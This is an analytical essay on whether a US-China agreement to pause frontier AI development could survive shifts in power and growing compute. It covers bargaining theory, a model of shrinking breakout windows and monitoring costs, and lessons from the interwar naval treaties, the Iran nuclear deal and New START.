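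An attack could start a nuclear war, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, especially one carried out with cyber or conventional weapons, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and not as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Good inspections can solve a trust dilemma, but a shift in power may bring it back if one party starts to think it would win the race.

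Researchers with a background in international security are mostly more sceptical. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) look at three ways in which the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might lead to preventive war. They conclude that such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

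Bargaining theory suggests a reason for the second finding. A state with a monopoly is strong now but will weaken when others catch up, and this combination can make a deal impossible. A state trying to prevent a monopoly is often already the weaker one, so it has less to gain from a fight. The leading party's fear of losing its lead therefore needs at least as much attention from drafters as the other party's fear of falling behind.

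Fearon himself thinks the fear of AGI goes too far, as he explains in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear powers are safe from invasion because each can retaliate. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon argues that AGI could guarantee neither. Nobody could test either one realistically, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a country with a huge economic and military advantage therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

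If Fearon is right, a declining party has less to fear, and an agreement could survive smaller breakout margins. He worries mainly that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within. But his argument about decline covers only national survival. A country that kept its nuclear deterrent could still lose trade, influence and territorial disputes, and it might leave an AI agreement to avoid those losses even if it would never go to war over them.

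Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government may attack because it thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. He lists three ways to prevent this. A state can hide or harden its facilities so that an attack is less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through transparency or shared technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. In an AI agreement, hiding facilities makes a state safer from attack but also makes that state's breakout time harder for its rival to estimate.

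The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. A pause would address Brundage's concern but could prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps, unless inspectors gave both sides reliable information about chips and training runs.

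Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspectors could do this without exposing too many of each country's economic and military secrets, because civilian and military AI are often identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. China might accept a cartel more readily than full inspections, but the cartel would limit neither side's growth, so a declining party would be no better protected. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems plausible for a dedicated government project but less so for Plan A, in which ordinary companies would keep training advanced models.

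### Can the stronger side promise restraint?

Perhaps the leading state could reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival's belief that AI might make such a threat possible is enough to raise the risk of an attack, so they don't assume that AI will do so.

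A promise is hard to rely on after the balance of power has changed, because a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger. Intentions also change. Officials leave office, so even if China trusted the current American government, it would have to wonder about the next one. Officials who remain may become more ambitious once they have the power to dominate others.

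Governments often make promises publicly because the penalty for breaking them is then greater. For this to work in a US-China AI agreement, the penalty would have to outweigh anything even a very aggressive American government could hope to gain. Otherwise such a government would act restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break the promise. American voters might not punish it for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited.

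Patell and Guest think that steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible could be more convincing than promises, but many need technology that doesn't exist yet. They are more hopeful about cases in which the rival is uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If Beijing gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a 12.5% chance of disaster. If American restraint lowered the third probability to 20%, the chance of disaster would fall to 5%. That might make attacking a bad gamble for Beijing, even if it still didn't trust Washington.

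### How likely Plan A's writers think it is to fail

Plan A estimates about a 50% chance that its deal would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. Friedman reports the figure as 48%, and says that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening. One author estimates about a 20% risk that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the parties to respond.

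These are judgments by the plan's own supporters. The 50% comes from one team member's separate analysis of how the deal might decline. The 20% is another writer's overall view, which draws on a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The writer also notes that neither country may be likely to try. No agreement like Plan A has ever existed, so nobody can check these figures against past results.

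A 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year if the risk is constant. A shift in power would make the risk uneven, with most of it in the years when one side expects to lose its protection. The two risks also overlap, since discovering a covert project could end the deal. If they were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 40%.

The risk from a covert project depends heavily on algorithmic progress. Half a percent of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents is 220,000, which would need almost 11 years to train the system in the running example. After three years in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would need less than five months. Plan A's open research makes such a speedup harder to prevent. The writer who gave the 20% figure estimates that a hidden project could use 38% of all AI progress if companies published their research,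 compared with 7% under strict secrecy.

The same writer gives a well-run version of Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, and a world with no slowdown a 20% chance. Governments that shared his view would be very unlikely to break the deal over a shift in power. A 50% chance of failure makes more sense if future leaders might see the danger differently or face domestic pressure that has little to do with the balance of power between the two countries.

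### What if AI changes power slowly?

All of this may exaggerate how fast power will shift. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. An army that gets a much better AI system still has to buy equipment, retrain people and change how it fights. By then, its rival may have a similar system. Katzke and Futerman, who warn of war, also think other states could probably keep rough military parity if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

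The mathematics also supports the objection. In the earlier example of a slow shift, a patient, declining state chose to fight a rival that rose over 25 years. If the same rise took 50 years, the declining state would keep the peace, because peace would be worth about 66 yearly prizes to it and fighting would be worth only 64.

The objection is strongest for economies and conventional armies. It is weaker for cyberattacks and AI research, where a small team can use a new system without waiting for a whole ministry to change. Slow adaptation can also be dangerous. OpenAI suggests that the closest historical parallel may be the early Cold War, when it took decades to work out how to live with new weapons and the world survived several close calls partly through luck. And if Mueller is right about beliefs, a government that expects a sudden shift may act before it finds out that the shift is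 slow.

The delay between training a system and gaining military power from it matters for breakout only if the rival can use that time. In year four of the running example, State B can finish training the prohibited system 36 days before State A can stop it. If B's institutions then need a year to turn the system into military power, A has almost 11 more months to respond. If the system can immediately improve itself or disable A's networks, A has no extra time.

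## Calculating how long a pause can hold as computing capacity grows

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop improving their most advanced AI but keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and do safety research. After two years, neither country's AI is any more capable, so the American lead looks the same as at signing. But a secret Chinese project started then would have many more chips, and would close the gap sooner, than one started at signing. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long such an agreement could last. In the main example it lasts about 19 months, although this estimate depends on several numbers that nobody has measured.

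### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI company that divides its growing computing capacity among customers, capability research and safety research. The newer paper adds a follower, which advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up knowledge from the leader, for example by adopting its algorithms.

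If the leader halts, the follower's own research keeps closing the gap at a steady pace. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, so it fades as the follower gets closer. The follower draws level after the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader halts.

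If diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap a month and at first brings 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months. That is twice the six months by which the follower trailed before the leader paused, because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. A follower that was six months behind and relied entirely on its own research, at a constant speed, would catch up in six months.

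Catch-up time is a kind of breakout time, in which the prohibited capability is whatever would match the leader's.

The six-month and 12-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements. Gan uses them to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The simple formula gives 80% for a six-month lead, 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81% for the six-month lead.

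### Why the time shrinks while the gap stays the same

Gan assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months, even during the pause. Quadrupling capacity only doubles research speed, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. Diffusion doesn't speed up, because the paused leader produces nothing new for the follower to copy.

After a year of pause, the follower could therefore do its own research twice as fast, which halves u to 1.95. The simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months after one year and 5.2 months after two. In the full model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

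A fixed deadline for detecting breaches would stop working as the breakout time shrank. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which is barely short enough when the agreement begins. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the breakout.

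### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to keep the agreement as the time shrinks. The countries first decide whether to accept and pay for a given amount of monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly carries on. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme and the two race.

Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the strategic benefits of AI at 4. If both pause or both race, they expect to share control equally. A catastrophe destroys everything. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

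| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| One breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time | 20% | 3.2 for the one that breaks out, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

The payoff from pausing, for instance, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each. With monitoring, a country that breaks out receives 3.2 if it gets away with it and 1.0 if it doesn't.

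Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate at which inspectors would find a breakout. At 0.05 a month, they would take 20 months on average. The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time the other country needs to restart after a finding. The chance of catching a breakout within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating stops paying when

m ≥ ξ ÷ w

Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the gain from an unanswered breakout to the gain from cooperating, both measured relative to a race. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, so with a 12-month window m has to be at least 0.032.

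Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. If C is the payoff from cooperating, R the payoff from racing and η the cost of each unit of monitoring, they will pay for it only if

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

With Gan's η of 27, the most monitoring they will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The monitoring needed for deterrence rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches this limit when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

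| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for the inspections and get a payoff of 0.70. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a country that expects the other to race will race too.

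Deterring a breakout is also much easier than protecting a country from one. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout before it is complete, but that is enough to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Inspectors would need an average of 31 months to detect a breakout that takes 12 months, so the average breakout margin is negative from the first day.

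A government that cares about security might reasonably reject those odds. Even the most monitoring both countries would pay for leaves a 51% chance of success at the start. Cutting that to 10% would require an m of 0.19, more than three times what they would accept. The agreement could then begin only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

### Monitoring costs, delays and the length of the agreement

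The example assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a breakout. The table shows the last month in which cooperation can be sustained if restarting takes longer, or if monitoring costs are higher or lower.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

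Halving the cost doubles the monitoring that both countries will accept and cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8. By that point, only about four months of the planned 36-month pause remain, and a breakout can no longer finish before the leader restarts anyway. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time at the start. Even a 74% increase over the cost in the example prevents the agreement from starting.

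Each month of delay means the agreement has to end about four months earlier to regain that month of window. This is because, by the second year, each month of pause reduces the catch-up time by only about a week.

Faster growth in computing capacity also shortens the agreement. If capacity doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation can be supported only through month 10.9. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5. Gan estimates that this commitment would reduce the risk under cooperation by about a third, which makes cheating less tempting and justifies more monitoring.

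### Why near-equal rivals have less time

The main example's follower relies heavily on diffusion, which fades. A rival with as many chips as the leader does its own research at full strength to the end. If it is six months behind and gets nothing from diffusion, its catch-up time d months into the pause is

12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 ÷ 2^(d/12)) months

This gives 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 after a year and 1.2 after two. The rival needs less than six months at the start because it has to make the same progress the leader made in the previous six months, but with more chips than the leader had then. Deterring the rival would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by this formula it would last only about five months.

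In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as strong as 1.7% of the leader's chips would allow. Epoch AI's ownership figures suggest a stronger rival, since Chinese companies had about 7% as much computing power at the end of 2025 as the five big American owners combined. If Chinese researchers got as much from each chip as American ones did, the follower's own research would be about twice as strong as in Gan's example. For a follower of that strength, Gan finds a catch-up time of 9.1 months and an agreement that lasts until month 8.0.

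This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, unless Chinese researchers get considerably less from each chip. If the window is around six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it is shorter than the critical window, and cooperation would be impossible from the start.

If the two countries' AI is equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring could deter that. An agreement is possible only if a country must build a substantial lead before its breakout does any harm. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough to do harm, two rivals with equal AI and equal numbers of chips can never sustain an agreement at the example's monitoring cost. If the required lead is nine months' progress, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months' progress, until month 12.4.

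Plan A, whose pause would last five years, resembles this last case because both countries raise the capability ceiling together. But Plan A forecasts much slower growth in computing capacity. Its forecast for 2034 to 2040, as quoted by Forethought, works out at 26 to 100% a year, while Gan assumes a fourfold increase every year. At the slower rates, Gan's formula for equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months gives an agreement that lasts between 22 months and five years. The middle of the forecast gives about two and a half years, half of the planned pause.

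The plan also estimates that ten times as many chips would speed up a takeoff about fivefold, compared with 3.2-fold in Gan's model. Using that figure shortens the two and a half years to about two. Cheaper monitoring could still make a five-year pause possible, but slow growth in computing capacity may not be enough by itself.

### Testing the example

Gan did not estimate the payoffs and says there is no evidence to base the values for survival and control on. Small changes to the payoffs can greatly change how long the agreement lasts. If the leader would get 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. It ends at month 2.9 if the leader's share is 60%, and at month 25.7 if it is 45%.

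It is also unclear what the follower would gain from a successful breakout. Suppose it starts cheating on the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. When the leader restarts, it soon passes the follower and, in month 39.6, becomes the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

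The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's data centres. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader would have much less to fear than the example suggests. A follower with more chips of its own would be harder for the leader to overtake again.

The game's risks are also lower than those in Gan's own simulations, which follow the AI Futures Project in assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. In the simulations, the risk is 2.3% if both countries keep a 36-month pause and 80% if they race from the start. If the example used an 80% risk and kept its other numbers, racing would be worth −0.2, which is always less than waiting. The leader would then rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring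 would deter the follower from breaking out.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Inspections alone could not sustain the agreement during the first six months.

A lower risk doesn't solve the problem, because it makes cooperation worth less. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or about three days. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 5.3. In Powell's formula, more fear of catastrophe makes a deal easier to sustain, but in Gan's model, a country with too much fear won't answer a breach, and one with too little won't pay for inspections.

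The simulated risks also depend on what happens after one country finishes. Gan mostly assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by intervening. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the second country instead continues until it finishes too, the chance is 79%, so the pause achieves much less.

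Another weak point is that Gan's main example holds the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months throughout the pause, even though the leader's chips are multiplying too. If a breakout by the leader becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's does, and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

The downward trend is much more robust than the estimate of how long the agreement lasts. Gan proves that the follower's catch-up time keeps falling towards zero as long as capacity keeps growing and both sides' AI stands still. In every variation that has a window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. The pace of the takeoff hardly matters either, since the agreement lasts until month 19.1 if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. Freezing the number of chips would stop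 this particular decline.

### How this differs from Powell's theory

Powell's theory is about a shift in the balance of power, but in Gan's model the visible balance stays the same while the capacity for a sudden breakout grows. An official who compared the two countries' best AI systems every month would see the same gap each time, and would have to track chips to detect the growing capacity.

The agreement can fail even if neither side is declining relative to the other, because more chips shorten both sides' response times. It fails when inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Cheaper inspections can therefore extend it, but they wouldn't solve the kind of commitment problem Powell describes.

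But Gan's game treats each review date separately, so it leaves out how governments act when they foresee an agreement failing, which Powell considers essential. If governments could see in month 12 that the agreement would fail in month 19, one of them might start preparing in secret to get a head start in the race that follows. Gan points out that regular renewal could also help, because two countries that expect to keep cooperating have more to lose by cheating.

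### What a user has to supply

Anyone who wants to apply the model to a real agreement has to replace these inputs.

| Input | Gan's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Catch-up time at the start | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth in computing capacity | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Effect of chips on research | Four times the chips, twice the speed | Assumed |
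| Value of survival and of control | 1 and 4 | Chosen for illustration |
| Risk if neither, one or both advance | 10%, 20%, 40% | Chosen for illustration |
| Cost of development and of pausing | 0.8 and 0.2 | Chosen for illustration |
| Cost of monitoring (η) | 27 | Chosen for illustration |
| Time to restart | None | Assumed |
| Time to respond to a breakout by the leader | 12 months | Assumed |

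A government could estimate the growth in computing capacity reasonably well from chip sales and new data centres. The payoffs are harder to estimate, because the government needs to know its rival's as well as its own, and the rival has reasons to misstate them. The government must also decide what kind of lead would be decisive.

Monitoring may be the hardest part to quantify. The model needs an estimate of what it costs to raise the monthly chance of catching a breakout by a given amount, and the research on verification doesn't provide one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 possible mechanisms by priority, but it bases the ranking on an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to locate facilities with 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and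 inspectors with more access would find more, but the 15% figure is hard to convert into a monthly chance of catching a breakout.

Longer searches may also not keep raising the chance of detection, as Gan assumes they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and that spreading training over many small clusters makes the search harder still. Inspectors who miss such a site in the first month may be no more likely to find it in the tenth. Deterrence in the example requires a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. If a cheat could choose a site that gave inspectors only a 30% chance however long they searched, more of the same inspections wouldn't help.

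Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors might mistake an ordinary computing job for a secret training run, or a government might withhold its evidence to protect a spy. If a false alarm led both countries to restart, each would lose 1.5 in the example, its entire gain from cooperating.

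## What happened to earlier arms agreements when the balance shifted

There is no AI agreement to test these theories on, but states have limited other weapons while the balance between them was changing. The naval treaties between the world wars had caps and replacement rules. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed around a specific breakout time. The United States and Russia had to cope with a growing third power under their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons.

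### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Five naval powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their battleships. The treaty, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit was 60% of the American one, although many of its admirals wanted 70%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet would have had to fight near Japan without a strong base nearby. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the judgement that this gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters."

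Japan's concession was also smaller than it looks from the numbers. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022), its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had planned a fleet of 16 large ships but admitted there was no chance of building it.

A state could replace a battleship 20 years after its completion and had to scrap the old one. But the treaty also banned nearly all new battleships for ten years, and the parties extended the ban to the end of 1936 in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), signed in London in 1930. The ban limited construction more than the age rule did. Without it, navies could have been building replacements by 1931 for every battleship completed before 1915, much like the wave of upgrades that a five-year rule for chips would allow. With the ban, the three largest navies started only two battleships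 in 15 years, both British.

The 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the competition moved to cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed to resolve this in 1927. The London treaty then gave Japan almost 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. To make this acceptable, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan would have 72.2% of American strength in heavy cruisers in 1935 and a shrinking share after that. The delay helped both governments sign, but it also meant Japan's position would start to worsen just as the parties met to renegotiate.

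Japan left the 1922 treaty at the first opportunity. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan's notice, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, came on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Ambassador Saito told Washington that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan demanded equal limits, the Americans and British refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936.

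### Why Japan left

A shift in power partly explains this. In 1934, Congress approved more than a hundred new warships over eight years, so Japan could expect its share to fall even if everyone kept to the treaty. But Japan could not expect to do better outside the treaty, because American shipyards could easily outbuild its own. Older leaders in the Japanese navy thought a building race would be hopeless, according to a diplomatic report published by the U.S. State Department. Unlike the declining party in bargaining theory, Japan acted early even though it would probably do worse outside the treaty.

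Domestic politics provides much of the remaining explanation. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving was rational for the navy as an institution, since its job was to oppose limits that it thought endangered the country. Civilian leaders should have overruled it, but Japan's system gave the navy too much political influence. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, emphasizes ideas more. In the 1920s, Japan's civilian and military leaders broadly agreed that a smaller navy was a fair exchange for recognition as a great power. That consensus collapsed when the depression discredited the entire old foreign policy.

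Defending the treaties had also become dangerous. An assassin shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi weeks after he had forced the London treaty through. In February 1936, rebellious soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi, who had resisted higher naval spending (*The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, The National Interest).

The other governments had lost interest too. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that Washington and London sent less senior delegations to the last conference than they had in 1930. Politicians had liked the treaties in the 1920s because they saved money, but by the mid-1930s, spending on warships looked like a way out of the depression.

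Technical evasion contributed least to the end of the Washington Naval Treaty. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), several parties broke the treaty in spirit or outright. Japan built cruisers well over the agreed 10,000 tons, but the limits on battleships held until they expired. Domestic politics probably did most to end the system, while the American building programme gave Japan's navy a good argument for leaving.

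Leaving the naval treaties also made Japan's naval decline relative to the United States much steeper. By 1941, Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet to about 30% by 1944. That forecast was one reason Japan attacked when it did, although the American oil embargo mattered at least as much.

### The escalator clause

The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. It dropped the ratios and limited only the size of ships and guns, with a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship. An escalator clause, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, let the parties exceed the limits if an outsider built a larger ship. To use the clause, a party had to notify the others, give its reasons and consult them for three months.

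Japan refused to say what it was building. Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. In a statement also published by the U.S. State Department, France made the same point and warned that it would face grave consequences if the limits rose. Hull then proposed in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom* that Japan's silence left the parties no choice but to believe the reports of oversized ships. He wanted no upper limit on tonnage. On 30 June 1938, the American, British and French governments compromised on 45,000 tons, which was more than Britain had wanted (Hansard, 1938).

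Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, almost eight months earlier. The escalator clause kept the remaining parties together under a common limit, but it could not restrain Japan, and they invoked it without knowing how large the Japanese ship was. An AI agreement whose trigger depends on an outsider's chip stock would face the same difficulty, so it should specify what happens if the outsider refuses to report.

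### The Iran deal of 2015

Before its nuclear deal with six other powers, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The negotiators wanted to raise that to about a year, not counting the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Iran agreed to run only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. For 15 years, it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

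Iran's breakout time was expected to shrink again as the country built better centrifuges. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that it could fall almost to zero after about 13 years. The deal addressed this with staggered expiry dates. The limits on advanced centrifuges would loosen after about eight years, the cap on the number of centrifuges would end in January 2026, and the limits on the uranium stock would end in 2031. Some inspections would last longer. A "snapback" clause let a party that accused Iran of a serious breach restore United Nations sanctions without facing a veto, but this power also expired, in October 2025.

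Critics argued that these expiry dates made it sensible to leave early. In their view, sanctions had pushed Iran to negotiate, and lifting them would let it rebuild its economy while it waited for the limits to end. Iran could then lawfully run a large enrichment programme, and the United States would have less leverage. They concluded that it was better to confront Iran while it was weak. President Trump called the expiry dates unacceptable when he withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018.

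This commitment problem is real, but it doesn't explain the timing of the American withdrawal well. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and the cap on centrifuges had more than seven years to run. The United States gave up those years in the hope that new sanctions would produce a better deal, which they didn't. Trump had also campaigned against the agreement and objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, which the deal did not cover. Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without Congress's approval. The expiry dates may have weakened support for the deal, but a president with Trump's views might well have left a permanent one too.

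Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. In April 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60%. Weapons usually use 90%, but enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach that level. By early 2023, an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Most of the drop in breakout time came from this partly enriched stock and from faster centrifuges. An AI model trained to just below a prohibited level could shorten a breakout in the same way, even if the number of chips never changed.

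In June 2025, after the nuclear deal's limits on Iran had collapsed, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and the United States joined in. This looks more like preventive action than the US withdrawal from the deal in 2018 does, since Iran's air defences and allies were unusually weak and Israel feared that waiting would make Iran harder to stop. That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. This restored the sanctions but not the limits or inspections.

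After more American and Israeli strikes beginning in February 2026, outsiders can't calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence. Its last known stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not been able to since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

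By a rough calculation, Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about a month if it can reach the uranium and has about 170 working IR-6 centrifuges, one of its better models. It could take far longer if the uranium lies under rubble or the machines no longer work. Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*, 2026) and has raised the prospect of enriching to 90% (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*).

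### The US-Russian treaties and China

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 survived the largest shift in power of any agreement discussed here. The Soviet Union collapsed months after signing it, but Russia took over the obligations, and the treaty ran its full 15 years from 1994. The limits suited Russia better as it grew poorer and weaker, because it could not afford an arms race and still had enough missiles to deter an attack.

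The United States, by contrast, was strong when it left a related treaty, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. It withdrew in 2002, citing terrorists and hostile smaller states. Finke quotes the withdrawal clause in these treaties, which requires "extraordinary events" that endanger a country's supreme interests. In practice, the country that wants to leave decides whether such events have happened.

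New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. It would last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, and either party could withdraw on three months' notice.

China was not a party to New START. It had perhaps 240 warheads in 2010 and about 600 by 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Under the treaty's cap, the United States would then have about 61% as many warheads as Russia and China combined, compared with about 87% in 2010. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figures include warheads that are not on missiles.

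In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to bring China into the negotiations. China refused, pointing out that its arsenal was far smaller. The Biden administration agreed to the full five-year extension of New START in February 2021, days before the treaty would have expired. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty had no suspension clause. The United States called the move legally invalid but stopped sharing its own data in response.

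President Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year. The United States and Russia made no formal deal, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that month that real arms control was impossible without China.

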